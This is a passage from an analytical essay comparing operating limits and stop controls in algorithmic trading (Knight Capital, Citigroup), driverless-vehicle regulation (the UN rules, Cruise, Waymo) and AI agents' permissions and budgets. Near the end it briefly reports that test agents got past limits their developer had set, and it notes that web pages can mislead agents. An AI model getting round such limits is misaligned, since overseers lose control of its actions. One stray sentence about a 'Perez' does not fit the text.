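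Senior staff noticed unusual positions building up as soon as the market opened. They could not quickly tell where the positions came from, and Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system. Its technicians looked for the fault while the router kept trading. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working properly, which started the old function on those servers too.

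### The rule that already applied

The SEC adopted Rule 15c3-5, known as the market access rule, in November 2010. Its adopting notice, *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010), describes a hypothetical faulty program that sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. If staff take two minutes to notice, it has already sent 120,000 orders worth $720 million. Stopping an AI agent late involves the same multiplication of rate by delay. The SEC concluded that the checks had to be automatic and take place before an order reached the market.

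The US federal rule *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011) requires a broker to reject any order that would take a customer, or the broker itself, over a preset credit or capital limit. The broker must also reject orders that appear mistaken because their price or size is out of range or they duplicate earlier orders. The financial limits must be under the broker's "direct and exclusive control". Before the rule, some brokers let customers send orders straight to an exchange and relied on the customers' assurances that they had suitable checks. Each year the broker must review whether its controls are effective, and its chief executive must certify that they comply with the rule.

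The SEC wanted brokers to measure exposure from the orders they send rather than the trades that result, because a fast program can send many orders before the first results come back. A broker may count an order at less than its full value if a reliable model shows that many such orders never lead to a trade. It may also divide a customer's limit among exchanges. If a customer has a limit of $1 million and access to five exchanges, the broker can set $200,000 at each, but it cannot then use unused room at one exchange to raise the limit at another.

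Limits of this kind form an operating envelope for trading software. A limit that catches a mistaken order stops it before it does harm. The rule prescribes a type of control, so it isn't a performance standard. It lets each broker choose the numbers because the SEC thought a "one-size-fits-all" model inappropriate.

### Why Knight's limits did not bind

Most of Knight's checks for mistaken orders were in systems that handled orders before they reached the router. The 212 customer orders were genuine and passed those checks. The mistakes arose later, inside the router, where no check compared outgoing orders with incoming ones. One control capped the prices of the router's orders, but it exempted orders for the opening auction that were received before the market opened, including these 212. Even without that exemption, it would not have stopped repeated orders at ordinary prices.

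Knight also had a limit that could have contained the damage. The unwanted shares collected in an internal account with a $2 million position limit, but Knight had not linked the account to anything that could block orders. Its unwanted positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second, so the account would have reached its limit within the first second. Knight eventually lost about 7% of the value of the positions, which would have been about $140,000 on $2 million.

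Instead, Knight relied on a person watching a screen. Its main risk monitor showed positions only after the trades had happened and sent no automatic alerts. It did not display the limits, so the person watching had to know them already. When trading was heavy, the monitor lagged and gave inaccurate reports. The $2 million limit was a control in name only, although Knight already had the computer systems needed to enforce it. Knight automatically shut down some of one trading group's strategies when they exceeded their profit and loss limits.

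The reviews the rule required did not find these gaps. Knight's staff had largely listed the existing controls and confirmed that each one worked as intended, without considering what would happen if the router malfunctioned. In March 2012 Knight's chief executive signed a certificate that the firm had "processes" to comply with the rule. He had not noticed that this was different from certifying that its controls complied.

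Knight had also had a warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data to quote prices in the live market, at a cost of nearly $7.5 million. Knight corrected that problem but did not ask whether its other systems could send mistaken orders. In October 2013 the SEC (2013) announced that Knight would pay $12 million to settle the case, the first enforcement action under the rule. The penalty was far smaller than the trading loss.

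### Limits and a kill function in the EU

EU law requires both pre-trade limits and a means of stopping trading. As adopted, the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), which the industry calls RTS 6, requires firms that trade by algorithm to block orders whose price, value or volume is out of range and to limit the number of messages they send to an exchange. They must also count how often a trading strategy has repeated itself and automatically disable the system after a set number of repetitions. Only a designated member of staff may switch it back on. Perez sometimes considers this sequence the safest.

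A separate article requires the firm to have a "kill functionality" that can immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders. This is a more complete stop-procedure mandate than Article 14 of the AI Act. The firm must be able to identify the algorithm and the trader, desk or client behind every order. It must have a policy on when to use the kill function, and its compliance staff must always be able to reach someone with access to it. Once a year, the firm must test that these controls can withstand twice the highest volume of messages and trades of the previous six months.

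The regulation also requires alerts to appear within five seconds of the event. At Knight's average rates, that was long enough to make about 7,400 trades and lose $850,000. Staff must then respond "in a timely manner", but the regulation sets no specific deadline. The kill function is therefore best suited to limiting errors that the checks have missed.

Cancelling orders would not have been enough at Knight, because completed trades would have stood and the router would have kept sending new orders. The EU regulation addresses the problem of new orders by also requiring arrangements to shut down the algorithm without causing disorder in the market.

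### Citigroup's $444 billion basket

A trading error at Citigroup in London shows how much automatic limits can stop and how much can get past them. On 2 May 2022, a trader wanted to sell a basket of European shares worth $58 million. According to the UK Financial Conduct Authority's *Final Notice* (2024), the trader typed 58 million into the quantity field instead of the value field. The order system created a basket of 58 million units of a share index, each worth more than $7,600, for a total of $444 billion.

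The trader checked the size in one field on the screen. Because a data feed was missing, the system had calculated that field using a price of minus one per unit. It therefore showed minus 58 million, the number the trader expected apart from the sign. Other fields showed the correct total.

The system then displayed 711 warnings in a single window, with only the first 18 visible without scrolling. Some were hard blocks, which a trader cannot override. The others were soft blocks, and the trader dismissed all of them at once without reading the full list. One of the soft blocks applied to baskets worth more than $100 million, but its message said only that the system could not calculate the value because market data were missing. A final window showed a total of about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

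The basket of 349 orders then shrank in stages:

| What happened | Orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Hard blocks in the order system stopped them | 58 | $248 billion |
| The algorithmic trading system did not accept them | 7 | $7 billion |
| That system's controls suspended them during trading | 242 | $163 billion |
| Nothing suspended them before the trader cancelled | 42 | $24.6 billion |

Orders worth $189 billion reached the selling algorithm. In just under 14 minutes, Citigroup sold $1.4 billion of shares, 24 times what the trader had intended. The sales coincided with a brief fall of just over 4% in an index of European shares, and the firm lost $48 million.

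The automatic controls blocked or suspended about 94% of the basket by value, but one more limit, a hard block on the basket's total value, would have stopped all of it. Citigroup's equivalent desk in New York had used such a block since 2013, and in 2022 it was set at $4 billion. The London desk had no block on total value, and its $2 billion hard block on individual orders was far too high to catch most of the mistaken ones.

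The algorithm's pace also reduced the damage. It was spreading the sales over the rest of the day to get a good average price, which in effect limited its speed and gave a person time to intervene. The trader noticed the error at 9:07 while checking something else, and cancelled the remaining orders at 9:10, after several attempts. This human stop was useful, but it came from the person who had made the error. Two teams whose job was to watch for such errors had failed to raise the alarm. One was covering for absent colleagues and did not act on 284 alerts about large orders. It phoned other desks and searched the news to find out why the market was falling. The other team, whose system filtered out most of the alerts, sent an email 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled.

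The FCA fined Citigroup £27.8 million. The Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises large financial firms, fined it a further £33.9 million (*Final Notice*, 2024). 11KBW (2024), the chambers of a barrister who advised the authority, describes the case as the authority's first enforcement action under its algorithmic trading rules. The authority criticised Citigroup for testing its systems one at a time and never following an order through all of them. Knight's controls had a similar gap, because they checked orders before the router but not after it.

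### Trading halts and the morning of 24 August 2015

Exchanges have their own automatic safeguards, which respond to prices whether or not anyone has made a mistake. *"Limit Up-Limit Down" Pilot Plan and Associated Events* (Moise and Flaherty, 2017) describes one that applies to individual shares in the United States. Exchanges set a band around a reference price, normally the average price over the previous five minutes, and do not allow trades outside it. If quoted prices reach the edge of the band and do not return within 15 seconds, trading in the share pauses for five minutes and then restarts with an auction.

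The exchanges proposed this system after the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when more than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60% away from their levels a few minutes earlier. Moise and Flaherty, who worked at the SEC, found that most pauses came from brief shortages of people willing to trade, after which prices returned to their earlier range. They also found no fall in cancelled trades, their measure of obvious errors, compared with the simpler halts the system replaced. They warn that exchanges defined such shortages differently, which makes the first finding less certain.

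A second kind of halt stops the whole market for 15 minutes if the S&P 500, an index of 500 large American companies, falls by 7% from the previous day's close. Both kinds act only after prices have moved, so they limit the spread of harm but do not prevent the order that caused it. An error may also move prices too little to trigger either halt. The SEC linked Knight's trades to price moves of more than 10% in only 37 of the 154 stocks.

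On Monday 24 August 2015, after share prices fell around the world, the pauses for individual securities took effect 1,278 times. Markets Media's *August Volatility Draws SEC Scrutiny on ETFs* reported that an SEC commissioner had quoted an estimate that about 85% of the day's halts were in exchange-traded funds, which hold a basket of investments and whose own shares trade on an exchange. Traders judge such a fund's value from the prices of the shares it holds.

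Many of those prices were missing or out of date. NYSE used a partly manual process to open trading on volatile days, and by 9:35, five minutes after the usual opening, trading had opened in only 38% of the S&P 500 companies listed there. InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* attributes the rapid fall in fund prices to the lack of trading in the underlying shares, because the exchange had held back that trading as a precaution. The falls then triggered the pauses, so in this account one safeguard set off another.

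The delayed openings also affected the market-wide halt, which required the official index to fall by 7%. Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility*, which reproduces the summary of an SEC staff report, explains that the index used Friday's closing prices for NYSE shares that had not yet opened there. The index therefore fell by only 5.2%, too little to trigger the halt. With up-to-date prices, it would have crossed the threshold: the largest fund that tracks it fell by 7.8%, and the value of the fund's holdings, calculated from current trades, fell by 8%. The safeguard was measuring the wrong thing, like the speed sensor in HSE's example of the stirrer, although it is not clear that a halt would have helped, since the fund had recovered past its opening price by 9:40.

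The pauses themselves may have made trading harder. The SEC's *Cornerstone Analysis of Trading and Market Quality Metrics on August 24, 2015* (2017), prepared by a consulting firm, compared three nearly identical funds that track the S&P 500. Trading in one fund paused twice. Between the pauses, its bid-ask spread (the gap between buyers' and sellers' prices) rose to more than 250 times its average, while the other two funds' spreads were about six times their usual size. Each pause also halted the market in options on the paused fund.

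This evidence is suggestive but not conclusive. A fund that is already hard to trade is more likely to pause, so the wide gap may have caused the pauses rather than the reverse. Gerig and Murphy, in *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015*, found that pauses followed from a surge in trading while people willing to take the other side withdrew. Most of the 462 funds in the Cornerstone analysis never paused, and only one of the 48 most heavily traded did. The delayed opening is stronger evidence that safeguards interacted badly, because it disturbed the prices that two other safeguards depended on, much as a faulty sensor in a chemical plant would disrupt every safeguard that shares it.

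### Who sets the limit, and who may override it

Under the American and EU rules, the regulated firm sets most of the numerical limits. It knows its business better than a regulator does, but the choice is still difficult. When the SEC consulted on its rule, some firms worried that a check for duplicate orders would reject genuine ones. A limit loose enough to avoid this will miss many errors. Citigroup's $4 billion block in New York was about 69 times the basket the London trader intended to sell. That block would have caught the $444 billion basket but not a mistaken basket of $1.4 billion, the amount the firm actually sold.

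Firms can also loosen a limit for a good reason and then forget about it. One of Citigroup's controls suspended trading in a share when its price had moved by 5% since the order arrived. In March 2020, when the pandemic made prices unusually volatile, staff raised the figure to 15%. Nobody reviewed it until after the error in May 2022. The FCA found that the 5% setting would have suspended more of the orders.

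The people a limit restrains should not be able to change it alone. Under the EU regulation, a firm may let a blocked order through only for a specific trade, temporarily and in exceptional circumstances. Risk management staff must verify the decision and a designated person must authorise it. Citigroup's trader could dismiss hundreds of soft blocks with one click. In another Citigroup system, which gave clients price quotes, traders changed the maximum trade value about 985 times between January 2020 and February 2021 without the approval that the firm's own policy required. The Prudential Regulation Authority says they didn't know they needed it. Only 31 of the changes were increases, but the approval rule did little to restrain the traders. A spending cap on an AI agent would have the same weakness if the staff who wanted the agent to finish its work could raise the cap themselves.

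Firms sometimes disable limits by accident. In January 2021, Citigroup's staff turned off a check that duplicated one elsewhere, and a software bug then disabled several others, including a block on repeated orders. As with an untested shutdown device in a chemical plant, nobody noticed the fault until the firm needed the block. In May, Citigroup's software began sending about 600 orders a second for a single share. The disabled block produced no alerts, so the firm's monitoring staff did not see the problem. The exchange noticed it at 14:27, and Citigroup had stopped the orders by 14:45, after sending more than a million. At 600 a second, up to 650,000 could have come after the exchange noticed.

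Firms also do most of the checking themselves. Under the American rule, the broker reviews its own controls. In the EU, the firm's risk managers write a yearly report, its internal auditors, if it has any, examine the report, and senior managers approve it. An outside authority can find weaknesses and still not get them corrected in time. The Prudential Regulation Authority told Citigroup in November 2020 that it had too few preventive controls, including checks before trades. Citigroup's own assessment in March 2021 found weaknesses on all 11 issues the authority had raised. By May 2022 the firm had many fixes under way, but its London desk still lacked the block on total basket value that New York had used for nine years. After the error, the firm installed one in 11 days.

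## Driverless vehicles: approval for stated roads, speeds and conditions

Regulators approve a driverless vehicle for particular roads, speeds, weather and traffic, which together make up its operational design domain. This is an operating envelope, like a broker's limits on orders. When a broker's computer rejects an oversized order, nothing further happens, but a car that reaches the edge of its domain is still moving, so either a person or the car itself has to respond.

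On 24 June 2026, a United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for self-driving vehicles, including those with no person ready to take over. Regulators in California and elsewhere had already allowed such vehicles on public roads, so there is also a record of how they behave in service.

### What the maker declares

Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, a law firm's summary of the draft rules, lists the conditions a maker must describe: the geographic limits, the types and condition of the roads, their speed limits, the weather and lighting, and the other road users the vehicle will meet. For example, a maker might declare that its vehicle will drive on the mapped streets of one city, at up to 70 km/h, by day and night, in any weather except snow, fog or heavy rain.

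The conditions can depend on one another. A vehicle fit for 70 km/h on a dry road may be fit for only 40 km/h on a wet one, so listing the speed and road-surface limits separately would allow it to drive at 70 km/h in the wet. Draft guidance summarised by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a website that tracks vehicle rules, covers these dependencies, but the drafters have postponed agreeing on a common vocabulary for describing domains.

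The limits only work if the vehicle can detect when it is outside them. The driving system may check this on standby, before it takes over the driving, and it has to keep checking afterwards. Location and speed are easy to check, because the vehicle can compare its position with a map and its speed with the approved speed. Fog is harder, because it impairs the cameras and laser sensors that the vehicle uses to measure it. How well a fog limit works therefore depends on how accurately the vehicle estimates visibility.

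The maker chooses the domain. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers in the United States, argues that makers have good reason to define it precisely, because a loose definition gives them more to test. They do, but they also have a reason to widen it, because a wider domain brings in more passengers.

### Whom the UN rules bind

The forum adopted the same technical requirements under two treaties. UN Regulation No. 185 falls under a 1958 agreement, under which national authorities approve vehicle types before sale and recognise one another's approvals. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 falls under a 1998 agreement that also includes the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

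Regulation 185 is not yet in force. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) gives an expected start date of about a month after the vote, but the formal treaty notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives countries six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the regulation will enter into force at the end of January 2027. It will not bind countries that object or give notice that they do not intend to apply it from that date.

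The global technical regulation was established by a vote on 24 June. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) records that twelve parties supported it, including China, the EU, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, while Albania, Azerbaijan and Tunisia abstained. It does not bind carmakers directly. According to the *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) from NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, each country is expected to start bringing some or all of the regulation into national law, and must explain in writing if it decides it cannot.

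Sidley thinks the United States almost certainly will not copy the global rules into its regulations. NHTSA is instead updating its voluntary guidance, and is taking comments until July 2027. China has moved faster, publishing a mandatory standard in July 2026 that is based on the draft global rules but is more detailed. GlobalAutoRegs reports that the standard will apply to new vehicle types from July 2027 and to all types a year later. The EU already has its own rules for approving fully automated vehicles. They also require a safety management system and reports from vehicles in use, according to the text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database.

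### Ten seconds at 130 km/h

An older rule, *UN Regulation No 157* (2021), covers automated lane keeping, in which the car drives itself on a motorway while a person stays available to take over. It originally allowed speeds of up to 60 km/h, and a later amendment raised this to 130 km/h. As the car nears the limits of what it can handle, it signals the driver to take over. If the driver doesn't respond, the car stops itself, but it must normally wait at least ten seconds after the signal before it begins stopping.

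At 130 km/h a car covers 36.1 metres a second, so:

distance during the warning = 36.1 × 10 ≈ 361 metres

Regulation 157 generally limits the braking in such a stop to 4 metres per second squared. At that rate:

braking distance = 36.1² ÷ (2 × 4) ≈ 163 metres

Together they come to about 524 metres. At the original limit of 60 km/h, the same sequence takes about 200 metres.

A car that knows where the motorway ends can allow for half a kilometre, and the regulation requires it to signal early enough to stop before a limit it can foresee. It may get far less notice of a fog bank or an overturned lorry, and then it has to brake or steer for itself, whatever the person is doing.

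This is better than a stop button in one respect, because the car keeps driving during the ten seconds and stops if nobody responds. But the handover brings back the problem of the person at the button. Someone who has been reading must look up, understand the traffic and take the wheel, just as conditions are becoming too difficult for the car. The European Transport Safety Council's *Briefing* warns that drivers who take their hands off the wheel pay less attention and react more slowly in emergencies. That warning is about assisted driving, in which the driver must watch the road throughout, and people who are allowed to stop watching are unlikely to do better.

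The new UN rules keep this arrangement for some vehicles. AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS*, a summary by a vehicle security company, distinguishes driving features that need a "fallback user" from those that do not. If a feature needs one, the car has to verify that the person is ready before it hands over control. The draft required the car to check continuously that the person was "awake" and "correctly seated", and the carmakers' alliance complained that the draft didn't define either term clearly. A person can easily meet both conditions without knowing what is happening on the road.

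GlobalAutoRegs summarises amendments that Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council proposed in the autumn of 2026 on how a car hands control to a person. The person would have to be in a position to work the controls and to have responded appropriately to the handover. Films and games provided by the car would stop as soon as the handover began. The car would give up control gradually and could take it back if the person was not driving safely. If too little time remained for a handover, the car would stop without attempting one.

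The same group saw a risk that readers would think the text requires the car to begin a handover whenever a user asks. For vehicles that need no fallback user, the group wants the car to do so only if it detects that the person is available to drive. This matters for any law on human control of machines, because an order to hand over can put an unprepared person in charge of a moving vehicle, whereas after an order to stop the car keeps driving itself until it is stationary.

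### Stopping without a person

A fully driverless vehicle has no user to hand control to, but it can still leave its domain, suffer a fault or hit something. It must then reach what the rules call a mitigated risk condition, usually a stop in a suitable place. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), the engineering body SAE International asked the drafters to make clear that vehicles with and without a fallback user must aim to stop in a safe location and obey the traffic rules after leaving their domain. SAE wanted to correct the draft guidance's suggestion that those without one could meet a lower standard.

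Unlike a petrol tank's, a vehicle's safe state changes from moment to moment. Stopping on the hard shoulder may be safe, but stopping in a tunnel, on a level crossing or in the fast lane is not. Whether it is safe to stop immediately after a collision may also depend on the collision. The vehicle therefore needs to perceive its surroundings well enough to choose whether and where to stop, possibly just after a fault has damaged its sensors.

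The rules leave much about stopping unresolved. In October 2026 the United Kingdom was still asking the other drafters how to define a mitigated risk condition, whether the driving feature should switch off afterwards, and what the vehicle must do next. SAE notes that the regulation does not define an unsafe place to stop.

Stopping as a precaution can cause problems when many vehicles do it at once. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's driverless cars held up traffic at junctions where the lights had failed. Waymo said that its cars could treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but that some asked remote staff for confirmation first, and the requests came in faster than the staff could answer them.

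People still have a part in driverless operation. A British paper for the UN drafters distinguishes remote driving from remote assistance, in which staff give information to a car that is driving itself, and from remote termination, which disables the driving feature until someone lifts the order. Remote termination is the nearest equivalent to a stop button for a whole fleet. The drafters left remote assistance for later work, and the British paper suggests new requirements for what a car should do when expected help does not come.

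### The maker's case for safety

The UN rules require a vehicle to drive "at least to the level of a competent and careful human driver". It must also obey traffic rules, must not cause collisions, and must try to reduce the severity of any collision it cannot avoid. The rules do not quantify any of these requirements.

The carmakers' alliance objects that nobody has defined the competent and careful driver in terms an engineer could measure. It quotes NHTSA's January 2025 admission that the data, methods and metrics for such performance standards "do not yet exist". The UN guidance leaves this to manufacturers. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, they should explain how they determine and apply the benchmark, and no single approach is presumed better than another. The rule, like Article 14 of the AI Act, lacks a measure of success.

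When the drafts reached the UN forum in March 2026, the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group explained that the drafts rely more on a safety management system, a safety case and monitoring in service than on pass-fail tests. GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) reproduces the minutes. Scholars of regulation would call this approach a management-based rule with a performance goal attached.

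A safety case is a structured argument that a product is safe enough for a stated use, made up of claims, the reasoning behind them and the evidence. For example, a maker might claim that its car will not hit a pedestrian who steps out from between parked vehicles on a 50 km/h street. It might argue that the car slows down wherever parked vehicles block its view, and that at the lower speed it can detect anyone who steps out and brake in time. The evidence would be track tests with dummies, thousands of simulated variations and records from real streets. An assessor can question each part separately. The tests may have used only adult-sized dummies, or the simulation may have assumed dry roads.

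The maker must have a safety management system, a set of company procedures for finding and reducing risks from development until the vehicles leave service. Auditors inspect these procedures. Makers must also combine simulation, track tests and driving on real roads, and show that the simulations are credible. An authority may run its own confirmatory tests inside the domain, at its edge or outside it. Tests at the edge and beyond are particularly valuable because they show whether the car detects the limit and how it responds.

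How much testing is enough remains a matter of judgement. The European Commission proposed guidance under which makers would explain their choice and number of scenarios for testing the fallback response. The proposal removed earlier references to statistical methods for setting the sample size. It still encourages makers to justify the number of participants in user tests with a calculation, and to include people other than their own engineers. A collision during testing requires an analysis of its cause. If the driving system played a part, the maker must show before approval that it has dealt with the problem.

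The obvious objection is that the maker writes the argument, picks the evidence and has a large financial interest in the conclusion. The Buncefield depot also had a safety report before it exploded. The carmakers' alliance makes a related complaint about the management system, saying that regulating a company's procedures does not set a minimum level of safety and depends on the judgement of the people involved. It prefers objective performance requirements, but says that nobody can yet write the main one.

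Supporters reply that experience on the road will test the argument. The University of Warwick's *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN* (2026) quotes Siddartha Khastgir, a researcher who worked on the rules, describing the safety case and continuous learning from deployment as their key features. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), the FIA, the international motoring federation, expects the true test to come from operational experience.

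### What the maker must report

Under the UN rules, makers have to monitor their vehicles in service, investigate safety-related events and report them to the authorities. Each vehicle carries a recorder for this purpose. If a maker predicts in its safety case that a certain kind of crash will be very rare, and its fleet then has three in a month, the prediction was wrong and the maker has to revise it.

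The value of reporting depends on which incidents must be reported. The carmakers' alliance thinks the draft thresholds would cover too many. One threshold is an injury that needs medical attention, which the alliance says could include someone buying a bandage at a pharmacy. Another is a vehicle having to be towed, which may happen after a minor knock to a sensor.

SAE has pointed to a gap in the other direction. According to GlobalAutoRegs, SAE reads the rules as not requiring a maker to report when a vehicle makes a fallback stop in an unsafe place or conflicts with other road users while stopping. An injury would have to be reported anyway, but repeated stops in the wrong place are a warning even if nobody is hurt, as the sticking gauge was at Buncefield.

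Near misses are useful because they are much more common than crashes. Researchers for the European Commission used American recordings of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes to test two simple measures: the distance to the vehicle ahead, and the time left before a collision if neither vehicle changed course. Given a randomly chosen crash and a randomly chosen stretch of normal driving, the distance measure would rank the crash as more dangerous 88.3% of the time and the time measure 83.2%, compared with 50% by chance. A regulator could track these measures across a whole fleet and act before injuries accumulate.

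Finding the cause of a crash may get harder because some makers now use a single AI model for the entire driving task, from reading the camera images to choosing what to do. Japan warned the drafters in October 2026 that such "end-to-end" systems reveal little about how they reach a decision, and that investigators may struggle to reproduce an error or trace its cause. A maker could then report a crash fully and still be unable to show that it had fixed the fault.

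### The pull-over that dragged a pedestrian

On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing the road and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The car braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with the woman underneath and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7 miles an hour. She survived with serious injuries.

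The car was within its approved domain, and the second movement was its automatic safeguard. Cruise had programmed its cars to clear the traffic lane after some collisions, which is reasonable unless someone is under the car. According to Cruise's recall report to NHTSA, which covered 950 vehicles, the software had wrongly classified the crash as a side impact, an error that can lead any safeguard with several possible responses to select the wrong one.

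The UN text has a simpler rule for this situation. In the version that the carmakers' alliance quotes, a vehicle that has been in a collision must respond by "remaining stationary unless directed by a road safety agent" such as a police officer. Cruise's car had detected a collision, so this rule would have kept it still even though it misjudged the type. The alliance objects that an agent may be slow to arrive in much of the United States. A car stopped in a fast lane can certainly cause a second crash, but the Cruise case makes it easy to see why the drafters preferred the car to stay put.

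California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, 22 days after the crash. Its main reasons were that the cars were not safe for public use and that Cruise had misrepresented information about their safety. According to the department, the video it saw at a meeting the day after the crash ended when the car first stopped, and it learned of the dragging from another agency. A law firm hired by Cruise later found that staff had tried to show the whole video over a poor internet connection and had not told the officials what was in it.

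Cruise also left the dragging out of its crash reports to NHTSA, and in 2024 it agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty. In a separate criminal case, it admitted submitting a false report. General Motors stopped funding its robotaxi business at the end of 2024.

This history complicates the reply to the objection about safety cases, because the maker also writes the in-service reports that are supposed to check its argument. The check eventually worked because California had a second source of information and the power to withdraw a permit.

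### School buses in Austin

American states generally require drivers to stop for a school bus that is letting children on or off with its red lights flashing. In October 2025 NHTSA opened an investigation after a video from Atlanta showed a Waymo car driving around one. The school district in Austin, Texas, then reported that cameras on its buses had recorded 19 such cases since the start of the school year.

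Waymo recalled more than 3,000 vehicles in December 2025 because their software could allow a car that had slowed or stopped for a bus to set off again while the bus's lights were still flashing. The recall was a software update, which Waymo had already finished installing by 17 November. The district continued to report violations after that date. In January 2026 the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents independently of NHTSA, opened its own inquiry. Waymo said nobody had been injured.

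The cars were on approved streets, at permitted speeds, in ordinary weather. An operational design domain restricts where and when a vehicle drives, but the regulator still needs a standard for how well it behaves there. A requirement that vehicles "shall comply with traffic rules" is only useful if someone checks compliance rule by rule.

Tighter limits on where and when its cars could drive could have contained the problem while Waymo worked on it. The school district asked the company to keep its cars off the roads while buses were picking up and dropping off children, but Waymo did not agree. The restriction would have been quick and easy to introduce, and nobody would have needed to understand the software, but the district had no power to impose it.

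The case also shows the value of evidence that the maker does not control. The district's cameras provided a count of violations and later showed that the repair had not fully worked.

### How the crash rates compare

Despite these failures, the best evidence suggests that driverless cars can be much safer than human drivers within a restricted domain. Kusano and colleagues at Waymo published a comparison with human drivers in *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2025. It covered 56.7 million miles that Waymo's cars had driven with no one at the wheel in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin.

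The study compared the cars' crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas and on similar kinds of roads, and adjusted for minor crashes that people do not report to the police. It counted crashes regardless of fault. Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes with a suspected serious injury or death. Such crashes are rare, so the range of uncertainty is wide, from 39% to 99% fewer. The cars also had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at junctions. Waymo has since published similar results for more than 100 million miles.

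Waymo staff did the research, but the crash reports they used are public, so others can check the counts. The figures for human drivers come from different kinds of records, so the adjustment for unreported crashes matters, though less for serious injuries, which the police usually record. The study also covers too few miles to show much about deaths. Americans have a little over one road death per 100 million miles, so average drivers would be expected to have fewer than one in the distance studied.

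The comparison group is everyone on the road, including drivers who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones. A car that beats this average may still not match the UN standard's "competent and careful" driver, who would never pass a school bus with its lights flashing. Cruise and Waymo also had the same kind of permission from the same state, so the result is evidence more about one company's cars than about the regime. It does show that a maker can run a large driverless service within a stated domain and injure far fewer people than human drivers do.

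### What the authorities can check

Of the controls described here, the approved operating domain applies first, because it keeps a vehicle away from conditions it cannot handle. The automatic stop applies when the vehicle reaches the limits of that domain, usually within seconds, but stopping can itself cause harm. Reporting happens after an incident and protects people who might be harmed by the next one.

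The manufacturer chooses the domain, interprets the benchmark, writes the safety case and investigates its own crashes. In countries that approve vehicles before sale, often only one authority assesses this work. When Switzerland asked whether every country that accepts an approval under Regulation 185 needs the required expertise, the British representative answered that only the country granting the approval does. A car approved by the least demanding authority could in principle drive in every country that accepts the approval.

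The carmakers' alliance claims that no authority can yet assess a safety case in the depth the rules call for. The alliance has an interest in saying this because it opposes such reviews in the United States, but the drafters have also found gaps. A British paper from September 2026 identifies requirements in Regulation 185 that have no matching provisions for assessing them. Until the drafters close these gaps, some of the duties may have no effect in practice. The rules provide for an independent review of the safety case, but the draft did not specify whether the reviewer must come from outside the company.

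The United States relies more heavily on monitoring after release. Companies must report crashes to NHTSA. In 2026 the agency sought to renew this reporting rule in a version that it says reduces the burden on companies and focuses on safety-critical information. People not covered by any such rule first recorded the school bus violations in Austin, using cameras meant to catch ordinary motorists.

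## AI agents: limits on permissions, spending and access

A company that uses an AI agent can fix in advance what the agent may do, much as a regulator does for a driverless car. The company sets permissions, budgets and quotas, which ordinary software enforces. These limits work well against countable harms, such as money spent, but less well when the agent's work is open-ended. In July 2026, test agents at OpenAI got past limits that the company had designed and tested itself.

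### How software checks an agent's requests

A language model by itself only produces text. It becomes an agent when other software carries out the actions described in that text. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) describes three steps: the model proposes an action, the surrounding software determines how to handle it, and then any resulting change happens in the outside world. The operating envelope, which limits the agent's permissions, spending and access, belongs in the second step, where the surrounding software can enforce it.

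Suppose an agent buys office supplies. The model writes a request in a fixed format to order 40 chairs from supplier 114 for a total of €1,800. A separate program checks whether the supplier is on the approved list, whether the budget has €1,800 left, and how many orders the agent has placed in the past hour. Only this program has the password to the ordering system, so an order that fails the check is not placed, even if the model writes a persuasive justification.

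*Agent-Native Applications* (Luo and Leon-Garcia, 2026) describes a design of this kind. A checking program can allow a request, block it, alter it or hold it for a person to decide. It might, for example, cut an order down to the permitted size or remove personal data from a message. The program also records each decision. An agent may ask for wider permissions within the envelope, but widening the envelope itself requires separate authorisation from outside the running system.

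Telling the model never to spend more than €20,000 a day does not create a limit in this sense, because the model may lose track of the total or follow a conflicting instruction that it finds on a web page. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) concludes from the EU AI Act's cybersecurity requirements that restrictions on an agent's privileges should be placed outside the model.

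The check only covers requests that pass through it. If the agent can also use a web browser in which an employee has logged in to a supplier's site, it can order there without the budget program counting the purchase. Structured requests are also easier to check, because they specify the action and the amount, and a program can test both. When an agent uses a mouse and keyboard instead, the program receives only a click at some position and has to infer what the click will do.

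Some rules are also harder to apply than others. The checking program can use arithmetic to determine whether €1,800 exceeds the remaining budget, but it may need a second AI model to judge whether an email gives away a trade secret. Luo and Leon-Garcia call this probabilistic enforcement because the second model will sometimes be wrong.

### The kinds of limit

The first limits usually concern tools and data. Security engineers follow the principle of least privilege, giving a program only the access its task requires. In a sample specification by Luo and Leon-Garcia, three agents share a research job. One coordinates, another can fetch web pages but not write notes, and the third can write notes but not reach the web. A malicious web page might mislead the agent that fetches pages, but that agent could not change the notes by itself.

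The specification also limits the coordinator to creating three helpers and using its tools 25 times. The whole job is limited to $1.00, 180 seconds and 40 calls to the language model. A person must approve each note before the agent writes it.

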